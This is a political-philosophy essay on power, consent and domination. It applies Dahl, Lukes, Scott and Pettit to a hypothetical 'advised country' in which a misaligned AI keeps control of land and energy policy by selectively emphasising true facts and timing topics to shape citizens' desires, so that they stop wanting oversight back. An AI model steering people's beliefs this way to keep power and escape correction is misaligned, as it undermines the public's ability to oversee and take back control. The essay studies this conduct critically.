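# Shaping what people want as a form of power, and whether an AI could dominate people who agree with it

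## Coercion, agenda control and the case of a consensus nobody contests

Political theorists distinguish "power to", the capacity to get things done, from "power over", one agent's capacity to secure another's compliance. Most of the debate about power in political science concerns power over, and the hardest part of that debate concerns people who comply gladly. Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that the powerful can prevent conflict by shaping what people want. Republican political theorists, above all Philip Pettit, hold that anyone who lives under another agent's unchecked power is dominated, even if that agent treats them kindly. These writers had human rulers in mind, but an AI system that advises most of a population raises the same problem, since nearly everyone may come to agree on something that happens to suit the system.

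Having power over people does not necessarily harm them. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. The coach's power over the players increases their own power to play well. Bales reserves "domination" for illegitimate power over others, and separates it from two losses that AI might cause. People suffer incapacitation when they lose the means to build a decent life, and humanity suffers disenfranchisement when it loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. In a footnote, Bales mentions another possibility, that AI systems could steer civilisation indirectly by shaping what humans prefer and believe. Bales says that this "isn't disenfranchisement" but raises similar issues, and does not name it.

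### Dahl's definition and the New Haven method

The usual starting point is *The Concept of Power* (1957), by the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl defines A as having power over B to the extent that A can get B to do "something that B would not otherwise do". If a man on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right, and they do, he has shown no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who directs a stream of cars off their usual route has shown some power, because the drivers would not have left it without his order.

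Dahl measured this as the difference between two probabilities. If p₁ is the probability that B does a certain thing when A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does it when A does not act, then the amount of A's power over B, in that respect and by that means, is M = p₁ − p₂. Dahl imagines a student, Jones, who has a 1% chance of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. A polite request does not change that chance, so M is zero. A threat to fail Jones in the course raises it to 99%, so M is 0.98. A must also act before B responds, and there must be some connection between them. It is less clear whether A has to intend the result. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, argues that in ordinary English, to "get" somebody to do something implies purpose. Yet Dahl treats M as independent of A's intent. By this measure, a father has negative power over his son if his requests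 to mow the lawn reliably make the son go swimming instead.

Dahl's formula does not mention a quarrel, and Max Weber's older definition, which *Studying Power* on the website Who Rules America sets beside it, does not require one. Weber defines power as the chance to realise one's will "even against the resistance of others", and someone can have that chance when nobody resists.

Conflict enters through the method, because nobody can observe p₂ directly once A has acted, and Dahl admitted that the data for estimating it would often be missing. Researchers can use an open disagreement instead. If B has said in public that the new school belongs on the east side of town, and A gets it built on the west, the researcher can infer from B's statement what B would otherwise have voted for. Lukes quotes Dahl's fellow pluralist Nelson Polsby, who thought direct conflict came closest to an experimental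 test of who can affect outcomes. He also quotes Dahl's own rule for testing any claim about a ruling elite, which is to find the decisions on which the elite's preferences run against those of other groups and see whether the elite regularly wins.

Dahl applied the method in New Haven, Connecticut, for *Who Governs?* (1961). He examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, recorded who had proposed what, who had vetoed it and whose proposals had failed, and counted each participant's successes. Different people succeeded most often in each field. Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city, and the school of thought that agreed with him took the name "pluralist".

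The definition, then, is much wider than the method. Lukes notices the gap and points out that *Who Governs?* itself counts starting a policy that nobody opposes as a rough sign of influence. Baldwin goes further, arguing that the 1957 concept already covers the forms of power that Dahl's critics later accused him of missing, that Lukes conceded as much in 2015, and that the dispute was mostly about measurement. Baldwin seems right about the concept, but it is little help to a researcher who has no way to estimate p₂.

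### Grievances that never become issues

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz's *Two Faces of Power* (1962), a reply to the pluralists, argues that counting who wins disputes leaves out the disputes that never take place. It describes a second face of power, in which a person or group works to sustain the values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues out of public debate. Bachrach and Baratz call this "the mobilization of bias", a phrase from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. They add that when this form of power is most effective, researchers can't trace it to any particular decision.

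*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) gives an example from a study of a small town, identified by the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators there had real grievances but kept them to themselves, because they knew that the town's dominant values were rural, that it settled everything by unanimous vote, and that people from outside the professions held the leading posts. A researcher counting successes and defeats in the town's records would find no dispute about the schools and might conclude that the administrators were satisfied.

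In New Haven, a citizens' commission neither initiated nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals, and Dahl took this as a sign that it had almost no power. *Two Faces of Power* points out that the same record is also consistent with a commission so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would have disliked.

The second face of power still leaves evidence for a researcher to find. Springdale's administrators could have told a patient interviewer what they wanted and why they had not asked for it. Some critics complain that a nondecision is a non-event and so nobody can observe it. Bachrach and Baratz reply that a researcher can find the latent issue and the bias that blocked it. This works only if someone has a grievance, even a private one.

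In the same article, Bachrach and Baratz go further and write conflict into the definition of power. For them, A has power over B only when the two differ over values or a course of action and B gives way for fear of what A will otherwise take away. This is coercion in the everyday sense. A robber who says "your money or your life" and gets the wallet has exercised power, while a robber who has to shoot first has used force instead. In their subtler example, a sentry levels a gun at a man in uniform and orders him to halt, and he does. If the man is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the gun made no difference, and they say that the sentry exercised no power over him. They call this relation authority, because B complies with a command that is reasonable by B's own values.

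That account is sensible for the soldier but less comfortable for a population whose values somebody has shaped, and they saw the difficulty. They call George Orwell's Big Brother, whose subjects must love him as well as obey him, a gruesome case of power turning into authority. But their scheme has no other label for it, because once the subjects love Big Brother and find his commands reasonable, the relation is one of authority.

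Dahl also recognized this difficulty, and in a passage that *Two Faces of Power* quotes, he grants that an elite might have so much influence over ideas and opinions that "a kind of false consensus" exists. In the next sentence he insists that nobody could confirm this without something like his own test, which examines a series of concrete decisions. He wanted a test because, as he complains in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (Dahl, 1958), believers in hidden rulers can always save their theory by positing another set of leaders behind the last one, which makes it "virtually impossible to disprove".

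In a passage that Daniel Little quotes in *Lukes on power* (2010), Lukes objects that both camps conceive of power in a way that only shows up where there is conflict, and then wrongly infer that power requires conflict. The objection applies fully to the 1963 article. It applies to Dahl's method but not to his definition, which allows for a B who never objects.

### The advised country

In a hypothetical country, nearly every citizen has consulted the same AI for twenty years about schoolwork, illness, money and politics. At the start of that period, parliament also put the AI in charge of land and energy policy, under a law that schedules the first public vote on taking back control for the twentieth year. The AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal its makers did not intend. Its goal is to keep control of both policies.

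Support for taking that control back falls from 60% of citizens in the first year to 2% in the twentieth. In that time the AI has threatened nobody, censored nothing and made no false statements. Newspapers print what they like, and the old arguments for taking control back are in every library. When people asked about land or energy, the AI chose which true things to mention first and which to dwell on. Citizens tell pollsters they have thought the matter over and are content. The description leaves open whether the policies are good.

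What, if anything, has the AI done to these people?

A researcher using the New Haven method finds almost no disagreement to count. Sixty per cent of the country once disagreed with the arrangement, but no decision was due then, so neither side won or lost. By the time of the vote, hardly anyone still disagrees. Bachrach and Baratz would have interviewers look for grievances that people had kept to themselves, but the interviewers would find only the 2% who still disagree and say so freely. Unlike the Springdale administrators, who kept their grievance to themselves, the rest of the original majority either stopped having theirs or died and left children who never had it.

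In the terms of Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 article, the AI looks most like an authority, because people find its advice reasonable by their own values. Its influence could also be what they call "manipulation", in which A disguises the nature and source of a demand and B complies without knowing that a demand was made. That label fits if the AI's silence about its own goal counts as disguise. Bachrach and Baratz leave unsettled whether manipulation requires a conflict of values, since they write in the text that it involves one but indicate in their table of examples that it does not.

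Dahl's formula does better, if an AI can stand in A's place (Dahl confined the relation to people). The response here is opposing or not supporting the return of control. In the twentieth year 98% of citizens respond that way, so p₁ is 0.98. Suppose that without the AI's selective advice the figure would have stayed at its original 40%. Then M is 0.98 − 0.40, or 0.58, which is a great deal of power over a whole population. But suppose people saw that the policies worked, and support for taking control back would have fallen to 2% whoever was advising them. Then M is zero, and the AI is like Dahl's man on the street corner, who commands drivers to keep right when they would do so anyway.

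The polls measure p₁ but not p₂, which depends on what would have happened without the AI's influence. That scenario is open to dispute. It might be a country with no AI, one with many competing AIs, or one with the same AI but no stake in land or energy, and each might have ended up with a different share of supporters. Dahl had a related problem when he tried to rank American senators by influence. A senator who guessed how the majority would vote, and voted with it, would rank at the top. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. An AI that told people what they were already coming to believe would likewise appear powerful.

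Asking what the AI has done to these people combines separate questions that can have different answers. One is whether it exercised power over them. That depends at least on whether its advice changed what they came to want, and for some theorists also on whether the change went against their interests. Another is whether it dominated them. The basketball coach exercises power without dominating anyone, while a master who could interfere with a servant at any moment but never does dominates in the republican sense without exercising any power. The advised country might therefore be dominated even if M is zero. The vote in the twentieth year complicates the answer, because it appears to be a check on the AI, but the voters formed their opinions on the AI's advice. The everyday word "subjugation", which means being wrongfully under another's rule, doesn't distinguish power from domination,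 so anyone who applies it to this country has to say which definition of either they are using.

It would be hard to tell how such a consensus had formed. A country's people might change their minds after looking at twenty years of results, or because of what an adviser chose to dwell on. In either case the figure would be the same 2%, and citizens would sincerely say they had thought it over.

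## Lukes's argument that power can shape wants

Steven Lukes wrote about this kind of agreement, in which nobody complains and an observer cannot tell why. In the early 1970s many Western Marxists were asking why workers consented to an economic system that, according to Marxist theory, exploited them. Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist writing in a Fascist prison, had suggested that a ruling class governs largely through ideas that everyone else has come to share. Lukes took up this question, dropped most of the Marxism and argued that political scientists could study the answer empirically. In *Power*, Lukes (2005) reprinted his 1974 essay almost unchanged and added two chapters in which he defends its conclusion but retracts much of its wording.

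### The argument of 1974

Lukes starts from the definition that A exercises power over B if A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. People affect one another constantly, so he thinks a useful concept of power has to say which effects matter. He believed that Dahl, Bachrach and Baratz all shared his concept of power and only applied it differently. This is doubtful for Dahl, whose 1957 definition does not mention interests.

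Lukes then argues that power does not require conflict, even though conflict makes it easier to detect. He points out that Bachrach and Baratz's own list of the forms of power includes manipulation and authority, both of which can occur without open disagreement.

Lukes then describes how power could work without open conflict. A can get B to do something B does not want to do, or get B to want to do it. Both methods secure B's compliance, so it would be odd to call only the cruder one power. He asks whether it is not "the supreme exercise of power" to give other people the desires you want them to have. Besides brainwashing, he has in mind the control of information, the mass media and ordinary upbringing, which all shape desires gradually. He finds examples in Dahl's own *Who Governs?*, which describes leaders as shaping their constituents' preferences as well as responding to them.

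The last premise concerns grievances. Bachrach and Baratz held that a researcher who finds no grievance, open or hidden, must presume that the consensus is genuine. Lukes replies that a grievance can be anything from a worked-out demand to a vague unease, and that people may have none because someone else has shaped how they see their situation. They may accept their place because they can imagine no alternative, because they think it natural and unchangeable, or because they value it, for example if they believe God ordained it for their good. He says that equating the absence of grievance with real agreement rules out a manipulated consensus "by definitional fiat".

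In the advised country, a twenty-year-old voter has never known a ministry that ran the power stations and may see the AI's control as natural. An older voter may remember the ministries but be unable to imagine anyone staffing them again. A third thinks the arrangement is a good one and can explain why. Pollsters record all three as content. If Lukes is right, the AI may have shaped what they want, but their contentment does not show whether it did.

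### Latent conflict and real interests

Lukes needs an account of interests that does not reduce them to wants. By his definition, A exercises power over B only when A goes against B's interests. If B's interests were simply whatever B wants at the moment, A could change them by changing B's wants, and once that change was complete, their interests would no longer conflict. A would then seem to have exercised less power the more thoroughly A had shaped B's wants.

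Lukes therefore defines people's real interests as what they would choose under "relative autonomy", and in particular independently of the power in question. A latent conflict is a clash between the interests of the powerful and the real interests of the people they exclude. Neither side has to notice it. Lukes calls it latent because he assumes the two sides would want different things if the excluded people knew their real interests.

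Lukes knew that this was a moral position as well as a method. In his sketch, which he admitted was crude, a liberal takes people's interests to be the preferences they express in politics. A reformist also counts the preferences that never get a hearing. A radical thinks that a system may produce the wants that keep people down, and asks what they would prefer if they were able to choose. Lukes took the radical view and concluded that power is an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people who use it will always argue about its proper use.

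Real interests also help to distinguish power from upbringing. Lukes quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor, who points out that people generally like the foods they ate as children. Their culture formed the taste, but it would be silly to say that it dominates them, because the taste doesn't conflict with any of their purposes or interests.

The advised country has a latent conflict if its citizens would choose, under relative autonomy, to take back control of land and energy. It is hard to say when they last had that autonomy. In the first year, when the AI had barely begun to advise them, 60% wanted control back, but they had not yet seen how its policies would turn out. In the twentieth year they have seen the results, but they have learned how to judge them largely from the AI. Lukes's test requires people who are independent of the AI and also know what it did, and the country has never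 had a majority like that. Lukes offers democratic participation as an example of the right conditions, but that doesn't help much here, because the country is about to hold a free vote in which most of the voters' reasons come from the AI.

The policies may also be good ones. Lukes considered a case in which A overrides B's present wishes in B's real interests, and he saw two ways to describe it. On the first, A has power over B until B recognises the benefit. On the second, B has a real interest in autonomy, so controlling B against B's objections can't be in B's real interests. Lukes found the second attractive but leaned towards the first, while admitting that it could seem to give tyrants "a paternalist licence". As a safeguard, he required that B, not A, identify B's real interests. If the policies are good, then on the first description any power the AI had over the original majority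 seems to have ended. On the second, the AI seems to have wronged those people for as long as it overrode their objections, however the policies turned out. Neither description helps much with citizens who grew up with the AI and never objected.

### What Lukes later changed

In 2005 Lukes called his original definition "entirely unsatisfactory". He had defined power by its exercise, but power is a capacity, which people can have without using. He had also treated all power over others as harmful, which leaves out good teachers and most legitimate authority. He now said the essay was really about domination, and specifically about how the powerful secure the compliance of the people they dominate.

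Treating power as a capacity affects how we would describe an AI that got its way without effort. The political theorist Brian Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and held that people have more power the more opposition they could overcome. Keith Dowding, who applies rational choice theory to politics, concluded that some groups are "systematically lucky" because the way society is arranged gives them what they want. His example was capitalists, who benefit when politicians facing an election avoid measures that would hurt business. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) reply that chance alone cannot explain why outcomes keep matching one group's interests. They add that powerful actors help shape whether other people recognise their own interests, and can do so without planning to.

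Suppose the citizens would have accepted the AI's control even without its selective advice. The advice then made no difference, as with Dahl's man on the street corner, and Barry would call the AI lucky. The AI might still have power in the sense Lukes adopted in 2005, since it might have been able to win over a hostile public if it had needed to. An investigator could look for signs of that ability on other issues, such as shifts in opinion that the AI had caused when events gave people no reason to change their minds.

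Lukes also revised his account of how domination harms people. He now says it makes them less free to live as their own nature and judgement dictate, a phrase he takes from Spinoza. Someone who stunts or misleads another person's judgement can dominate that person even if the resulting policies are sound. This account suits the advised country better than the 1974 definition does, because a good energy policy no longer shows that the country isn't dominated. But Lukes surveys several accounts of what nature and judgement "dictate", including rationality, practical wisdom and the capabilities that any human life requires. He finds more than one of them defensible, and doesn't claim that they all lead to the same conclusion.

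Lukes also conceded that a single person has many interests, which can conflict. His example is a devout Christian who refuses a life-saving treatment because she believes accepting it would damn her. The citizens of the advised country have an interest in both cheap electricity and governing themselves. If the AI serves one interest at the expense of the other, nobody can say what the citizens' real interest is without ranking the two.

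Schweitzer Online's catalogue entry for *Power* lists two further chapters in the 2021 third edition, "Domination and Consent" and "Exploring the Third Dimension". In a 2025 preface published by Circus Bazaar, Lukes counts any capacity to secure people's compliance as power over them, whether it helps or harms them, though he attributes this power to agents and not to machines. His general definition of power therefore no longer includes harm, but his account of domination still does, so the difficulties about real interests remain.

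### Who is the analyst to say?

People suffer from false consciousness when their beliefs and desires hide their own interests from them. The phrase has a bad history. The Hungarian Marxist György Lukács held that the true consciousness of the working class consisted of the reactions that would be rational for people in their economic position, not the sum or average of what workers thought. Party officials could then claim to know what those reactions were. The related word "ideology" has problems too, and Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, complains that writers use it for "a dizzying array of phenomena".

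Critics said that Lukes had revived the old arrogance of claiming to know people's interests better than they do. In a passage Lukes quotes, the political scientist Colin Hay mocks the enlightened academic who looks down from an ivory tower on people too drugged by propaganda to see their own interests. Michael Rosen, a philosopher and historian of ideas, asks what entitles a critic of society to assume that he can see the truth when the people he studies cannot. Polsby had raised a similar worry in 1963 about analysts who assign interests to a class and then call its members deluded for disagreeing.

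Lukes agrees that Marxists focused too narrowly on class and were often dogmatic. But he will not give up the outside standpoint, because nobody can claim that power has shaped a person's beliefs without judging those beliefs by something other than the beliefs themselves. He proposes to understand false consciousness as the effect of a "power to mislead", which includes censorship, disinformation and anything else that makes an arrangement that people could change look natural.

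That alone shows only that the theory needs an outside standpoint. A survey that Lukes takes from the economist Amartya Sen suggests that observers sometimes have one. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked widows and widowers about their health. Only 2.5% of the widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of the widowers, although women were markedly worse off in health and nutrition. A doctor could correct the widows about their health without claiming to know better than they did how to live.

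The kind of mistake therefore matters. Leiter, in *How Are Ideologies False*, argues that ideological beliefs are false in a way that goes against the interests of the people who hold them. People can be wrong about what is good for them in itself, or about how to get it. Lukes and Haglund give an example of a mistake about means, from Thomas Frank's book on politics in Kansas. Republicans there often presented the repeal of the estate tax as help for small farmers, but farms made up only a tiny share of the assets the tax covered each year, and the very rich gained most from repeal. A farmer who supported repeal to save the farm had made a factual mistake that anyone could check.

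Some citizens of the advised country may have made a mistake of this kind. They may want secure energy and believe that only the AI can provide it, because it has described every failure of the old ministries at length and rarely mentioned their successes. Each statement was true, but the citizens' conclusion could still be false, and engineers could test it. Other citizens have stopped caring whether people or an AI governs them. An analyst who calls that a mistake must hold that self-government is good for people who do not want it, and the paternalism objection then applies in full.

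Ted Benton, a sociologist and an early critic, attacked the test for real interests. Lukes says that B identifies them, but B would do so only under conditions that do not exist, so an observer has to guess at B's choice and is still speaking for B. Benton also asks how anyone would know that enough of A's power had gone, or that no third party had taken A's place, and why choices made under relative autonomy should count for more than others. And if the imagined upbringing differs enough from the real one, he doubts that the person choosing would still be the same person. (Alan Bradshaw made a related complaint, that the test leads towards an absurdly asocial world.) In the advised country, the doubt about identity is strongest for the young. A citizen of sixty can compare her present political opinions with those she held before the AI arrived, but a citizen of twenty-two, who learned to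 read with the AI, has no earlier opinions to compare.

Benton also described what he called the paradox of emancipation. Socialists wanted the oppressed to free themselves, but they also believed that the existing order had distorted what the oppressed thought and wanted. If socialists respected those wants, nothing would change, but if they overrode them, the oppressed would not have freed themselves. The 2% in the advised country who still want control back face the same choice. They can accept the vote and leave the AI in control, or take control from it against the will of nearly everyone else.

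Lukes replies that false consciousness is always partial, so people under its influence can still begin to question it. He also draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who reports that members of women's development groups in Andhra Pradesh, India, quickly stopped seeing traditions of deference as good. Lukes counts this as evidence about the women's real interests, provided that no third party was pressing the new opinions on them. This weakens Benton's paradox, because the women did the rethinking themselves. The advised country could similarly let groups of citizens study land policy for a year without the AI. If most of them still favoured the AI's control, that would be evidence against a latent conflict.

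His other answer is that what counts as a real interest depends on what the analyst is trying to explain and on the framework used, so there is no single, final set. The analyst has to justify both choices. A materialist will look at incomes, and a follower of Nussbaum will look at whether people can live a fully human life. This is more modest than Lukács's view, but it has a drawback. The two analysts could agree on every fact about a prosperous advised country, yet the follower of Nussbaum could find a serious conflict there while the materialist finds none.

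Lukes returned to the subject in a 2011 essay, "In Defense of 'False Consciousness'", and Harcourt (2011) responded in the same volume with *Radical Thought from Marx, Nietzsche, and Freud, through Foucault*. In his abstract, which the blog post *Looking For Like-ness* (2011) reproduces, Harcourt calls the defence forceful but objects that Lukes treats false consciousness and "truth regimes" as mutually exclusive. Harcourt instead sees family resemblances between the two traditions. A truth regime, in Michel Foucault's sense, is a society's way of deciding which statements to accept as true, a process he thought involved power. Lukes has reason to keep the two ideas apart, because if power settles what counts as true, a critic has no independent standard by which to call anyone misled. The advised country gives some support to both men. Whether the AI's policies work is a question with a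 true answer, as Lukes's argument requires, but after twenty years the AI may also have influenced what its users accept as a good reason or a reliable source.

### People who only pretend to agree

James Scott, a political scientist who studied peasant societies, doubted that the oppressed believe what they appear to believe. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), which Lukes discusses at length, he contrasts the "public transcript", the deference that subordinates perform in front of the powerful, with "hidden transcripts", what they say among themselves. Slaves had these conversations in their quarters and at secret religious meetings, and villagers had them in taverns. Subordinates also voiced dissent in public, disguised as gossip, jokes, songs and folktales.

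Scott distinguishes two theories of false consciousness and rejects both for the societies he studied. In the thick version, subordinates believe in the values that justify their position. In the thin version, they merely resign themselves to it because they think the social order is natural and inevitable. Scott answers that slaves and serfs could easily imagine their masters' fall, and that they rebelled often, although they nearly always lost. If they misjudged their situation, they were too hopeful. But he allows that people may accept their subordination when they expect to rise out of it one day, or when the authorities have abolished every place where they could talk freely, as in some prisons and thought-reform camps.

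Lukes finds Scott's evidence impressive but thinks Scott concludes too much from it. Most of it comes from slavery, serfdom and caste, where masters used open force and subordinates had every reason to pretend. Scott himself suggests that coercion makes people less likely to comply willingly. Willing compliance should then be more common where there is less coercion, and Scott's cases provide little evidence about those settings. Lukes also asks about "all the unwise peasants", and points out that the same person can resent a master at one time and take the master's rank for granted at another.

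Scott's method would still be worth using in the advised country. A researcher could compare what people say in bars and kitchens with what they tell pollsters. But the AI has threatened nobody, and the 2% who disagree do so freely, so the other 98% have no obvious reason to hide their views. If they are sincere, then of the three voters described earlier, the one who approves of the AI's control fits Scott's thick version, while the one who finds it natural and the one who cannot picture a replacement fit the thin version.

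The country also differs from Scott's societies in who hears people's doubts. Slaves could develop a hidden transcript because their masters were absent from the quarters at night, whereas a citizen with doubts about the AI may well raise them with the AI itself. The bars are still open, but some of the conversation that once happened there now includes the AI being discussed.

### The missing mechanism

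Someone who attributes sincere agreement to power still has to explain how the power worked. In *Lukes on power*, Daniel Little complains that Lukes analyses what "power" means but says very little about the social mechanisms behind it.

Rosen made this objection most forcefully, in *On Voluntary Servitude* (1996). He argued that theories of ideology treat a society as a system that generates the beliefs it needs to survive, but that nobody has shown how a society could do this. A belief's usefulness to the rulers does not explain why the ruled hold it. He also thought that there is often a simpler explanation. Even when people see their interests clearly, a large population may obey a small elite because no one dares to rebel without knowing that others will join in.

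The social theorist Jon Elster offered a psychological alternative, which Lukes discusses in detail. Elster uses the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Nobody deceived the fox; it gave up the desire, which reduced its frustration. Elster thinks people often resign themselves to their circumstances this way. He also doubts that rulers could produce resignation on purpose, because he thinks it is a mental state that a deliberate attempt to produce it would undermine.

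Lukes sees no reason to put resignation in that class. He adds that power can shape desires without anyone intending it, and that a belief may persist because it benefits rulers. He agrees with Elster that a charge of manipulation needs evidence. His book's best account of how power shapes desires comes from John Stuart Mill's *The Subjection of Women* (1869). Mill argues that because the sexes are attracted to each other, and a wife could gain almost any privilege or achieve almost any social ambition only through her husband, being attractive to men became the main aim of girls' education. Men then taught girls that meekness and submission were a large part of being attractive. Readers can check each step against the law and schoolbooks of the time.

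These doubts have less force in the advised country than in the cases Rosen had in mind. Fear of acting alone cannot explain the 98%, since anyone who wants control back needs only to vote for it. We also don't have to suppose that society somehow produces useful beliefs by itself, because the AI has a goal and talks to nearly everyone. If it can also see how people respond and adjust what it mentions next, it has the kind of feedback Elster asked for.

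Even if a mechanism could have changed what people want, it may have had little effect. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, whom Lukes quotes, argues that "delusions cannot be perpetuated on a mass scale", and that workers consent to capitalism as long as they can improve their lives under it. If electricity bills fell for twenty years and the rivers got cleaner, people may have changed their minds because of those improvements. Selective advice could have contributed to the change, or coincided with it without causing it.

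### Where persuasion ends

The AI in the advised country gave people true information, as an honest teacher does. Lukes asked in 1974 whether rational persuasion is a form of power, and answered "both yes and no". When A persuades B, A causes B to think something B would not otherwise have thought, which looks like power. But B accepts A's reasons autonomously, so the reasons, rather than A, seem to have changed B's mind. Lukes saw no way to resolve the contradiction.

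Baumann and Cramer (2017) argue in *Power, Soft or Deep* that when one person persuades another by argument, neither has power over the other, because recognising a good argument takes at least as sophisticated an ability as persuading someone with one. They regard indoctrination, brainwashing and manipulation as better candidates for power over people's preferences.

They also separate preferences from goals. Preferences are fairly stable rankings of what a person would like, while goals depend on those preferences and on what the person believes the circumstances are. Someone who prefers to walk when it is sunny and read when it rains will plan to stay in if told that it is raining. A robber's threat likewise changes the victim's goal without changing their preferences. The victim already preferred life to the wallet, and the threat makes it dangerous to keep the wallet. Baumann and Cramer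 describe a deeper form of power that changes the preferences themselves, so that no conflict arises.

By this standard, the AI may have left many citizens' preferences unchanged. A woman who always wanted the grid run by whoever would do it best, and who now believes that is the AI, has a new goal but the same preference. Lukes would still count her case as power if the AI had misled her, because his third dimension covers perceptions and beliefs as well as preferences. If a man has stopped caring about self-government, his underlying preferences have changed. Both will vote to leave the AI in charge, so a pollster who asks only about the vote can't tell them apart.

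Baumann and Cramer's reason for excluding rational persuasion does not clearly cover the AI. Its users can judge the arguments it gives them, but not the ones it never mentioned. The AI knows what it left out and that it wants to keep control, but its users don't. Lawyers and newspaper editors also choose which true things to emphasise, and few people would say that a reader who agrees with an editorial is under the editor's power. But a reader usually knows that an editorial takes a side, and can easily buy another paper. The citizens of the advised country don't know that their adviser takes a side, although they have other papers too.

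The dispute over "nudging", which Lukes reviews in his 2025 preface, raises similar issues. A nudge arranges a choice so that people tend to pick a certain option, while leaving the other options open. Its defenders say it helps people avoid errors. Critics answer that it exploits biases instead of engaging people's reasoning, and that it may serve whoever designs it. Lukes cites research suggesting that teaching people simple skills, such as how to understand risks, could work better than nudging them. An AI that taught its users how to compare energy policies, told them its aims and gave them the best case for taking control back would be much closer to a teacher. The AI in the advised country did none of this, though many of the reasons it gave people may have been good.

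## Republican domination and whether changing a desire counts as interference

Lukes has to show that power changed what people want before he can blame their agreement on it. Republican theorists don't, because they ask what one party is in a position to do to another. They can therefore call people unfree even when nobody has changed their minds or blocked their choices. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to ancient Rome, where slaves depended on their master's will, however much latitude he gave them, and free citizens could choose as they wished under the protection of the law.

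### Three conditions and a kindly master

Pettit gave domination its standard definition in his book *Republicanism* (1997). According to *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* (2018), one party dominates another if it has a capacity to interfere on an arbitrary basis with choices open to the other. A party with this capacity dominates the other even if it never uses it.

Pettit had explained similar conditions more fully a year earlier in "Freedom as Antipower", which appeared in Portuguese as *Liberdade como antipoder* (Pettit, 2010). He says the capacity must be ready for use, unlike that of the man in the old joke who doesn't know whether he can play the piano because he has never tried. Instead of interference on an arbitrary basis, he writes of interference with impunity and at will, meaning that the powerful party faces no penalty and needs nobody's permission. Because domination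 concerns only certain choices, a husband may dominate a woman at home and an employer may dominate her at work, while neither has power over the rest of her life.

The usual illustration is the slave of a kindly master. In Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), the master lets her slave do whatever he wants, but he acts only with her permission. The slave seems free by Isaiah Berlin's definition of freedom as the absence of interference, but republicans call him unfree. They also deny that he could free himself by flattering his master, since flattery makes her less likely to interfere but leaves her just as able to. Pettit gives a modern example of an employer who could fire workers for speaking out about the government but lets them say what they like at election time.

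By this definition, the AI in the advised country may have dominated the citizens from the day it took over land and energy policy. It could have raised a critic's electricity bill or blocked her plans for her land, and for twenty years the public had no vote that could stop it. If nothing else could have stopped it either, then it dominated them even though it never did these things and people came to like it.

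If changing what people want counts as interfering with them, then even an AI that only gave advice could dominate a country.

### Is changing a desire a way of interfering?

Pettit's list of the ways to interfere has changed over the years. In 1996, he described interference as a more or less intentional attempt to worsen the situation in which someone makes a choice. He listed physical restraint, punishment, threats and manipulation. Manipulation included controlling the agenda, rigging the consequences of what people do, and shaping their beliefs and desires by deception or other non-rational means.

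He also explained how shaping a desire can make a choice worse. Someone who faces a choice has a set of options, expects a certain payoff from each, and gets an actual payoff from the one they take. Locking a door removes an option. Punishment changes the actual payoff. A threat changes the expected payoff, and so does shaping a desire by non-rational means, because people expect less from an option once they no longer want what it offers.

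Pettit (2024) gives a shorter list in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, where he writes that someone can hinder a choice by removing an option, replacing it or misrepresenting it. A penalty replaces an option. If you would lose your job for criticising the government, the option of criticising it has been replaced by the option of criticising it and losing your job. Misrepresenting an option includes lying about it and manipulating how someone perceives or understands it. His September 2026 paper gives the same three ways and adds credible threats to use them, but neither list mentions desires.

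Pettit may not have meant to exclude them. Capasso, in *Manipulation as digital invasion*, reads Pettit's work from 1996 to 2012 together and treats all manipulation as a form of misrepresentation. Capasso notes that in 2008 Pettit still counted hypnosis and brainwashing as extreme kinds of interference. On this reading, a manipulator need not say anything false. Correct arguments or a flood of information can be manipulative if they leave people unsure how and why someone has influenced them. Pettit calls what happens to these people "forming your will in the dark".

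But desires are hard to fit back into Pettit's theory. Thomas Hobbes held that an obstacle makes you unfree only if it blocks something you want to do. Berlin objected that prisoners could then free themselves by learning to like prison. Pettit calls this objection devastating, and concludes with Berlin that a choice is free only if every option is open, including the ones the chooser doesn't want. On this view, the contented prisoner is still unfree because his door is locked. The view has more trouble with a prisoner whose warden conditions him to love his cell and then unlocks the door. Every option is now open, and he knows it. The conditioning changed only his desires, and under the theory those don't affect whether he is free.

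An AI could change what a whole population wants while leaving every option open and describing each one accurately. Citizens could still vote to bring back the old ministries, and they would know that they could and have an accurate idea of what would happen if they did.

One of them, a teacher, used to care deeply about self-government. The AI gave her arguments against it, and she thought them over for a year and found them good. The AI hasn't interfered with her under either list, because the 1996 list covers only deceptive or non-rational influence.

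Her neighbour stopped caring in a different way. For years the AI brought up politics only late at night, when he was tired and irritable, and talked about his garden whenever he was in a good mood. It told him nothing false. He now finds the subject of self-government tiresome. By the 1996 list this is interference, because the AI worked on his desire by non-rational means. By the later list it probably isn't, because he can vote either way without penalty and understands what he would be voting for. To call it misrepresentation, someone would have to argue that his boredom is a distorted perception of the option.

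The neighbour's case could also fit the later list in another way. Pettit holds that two courses of action are different options only if the difference between them matters to the chooser or conventionally counts as mattering. A letter and an email to a newspaper are the same option for someone who doesn't care how the message arrives. If the neighbour no longer cares who governs, good energy policy from ministers and from an AI might be the same option for him. The AI would then have removed an option by making him indifferent. Pettit does not draw this conclusion, and his condition about convention seems to block it, since most societies treat self-government as important. But in a country where nearly everyone has stopped caring, the convention may change too.

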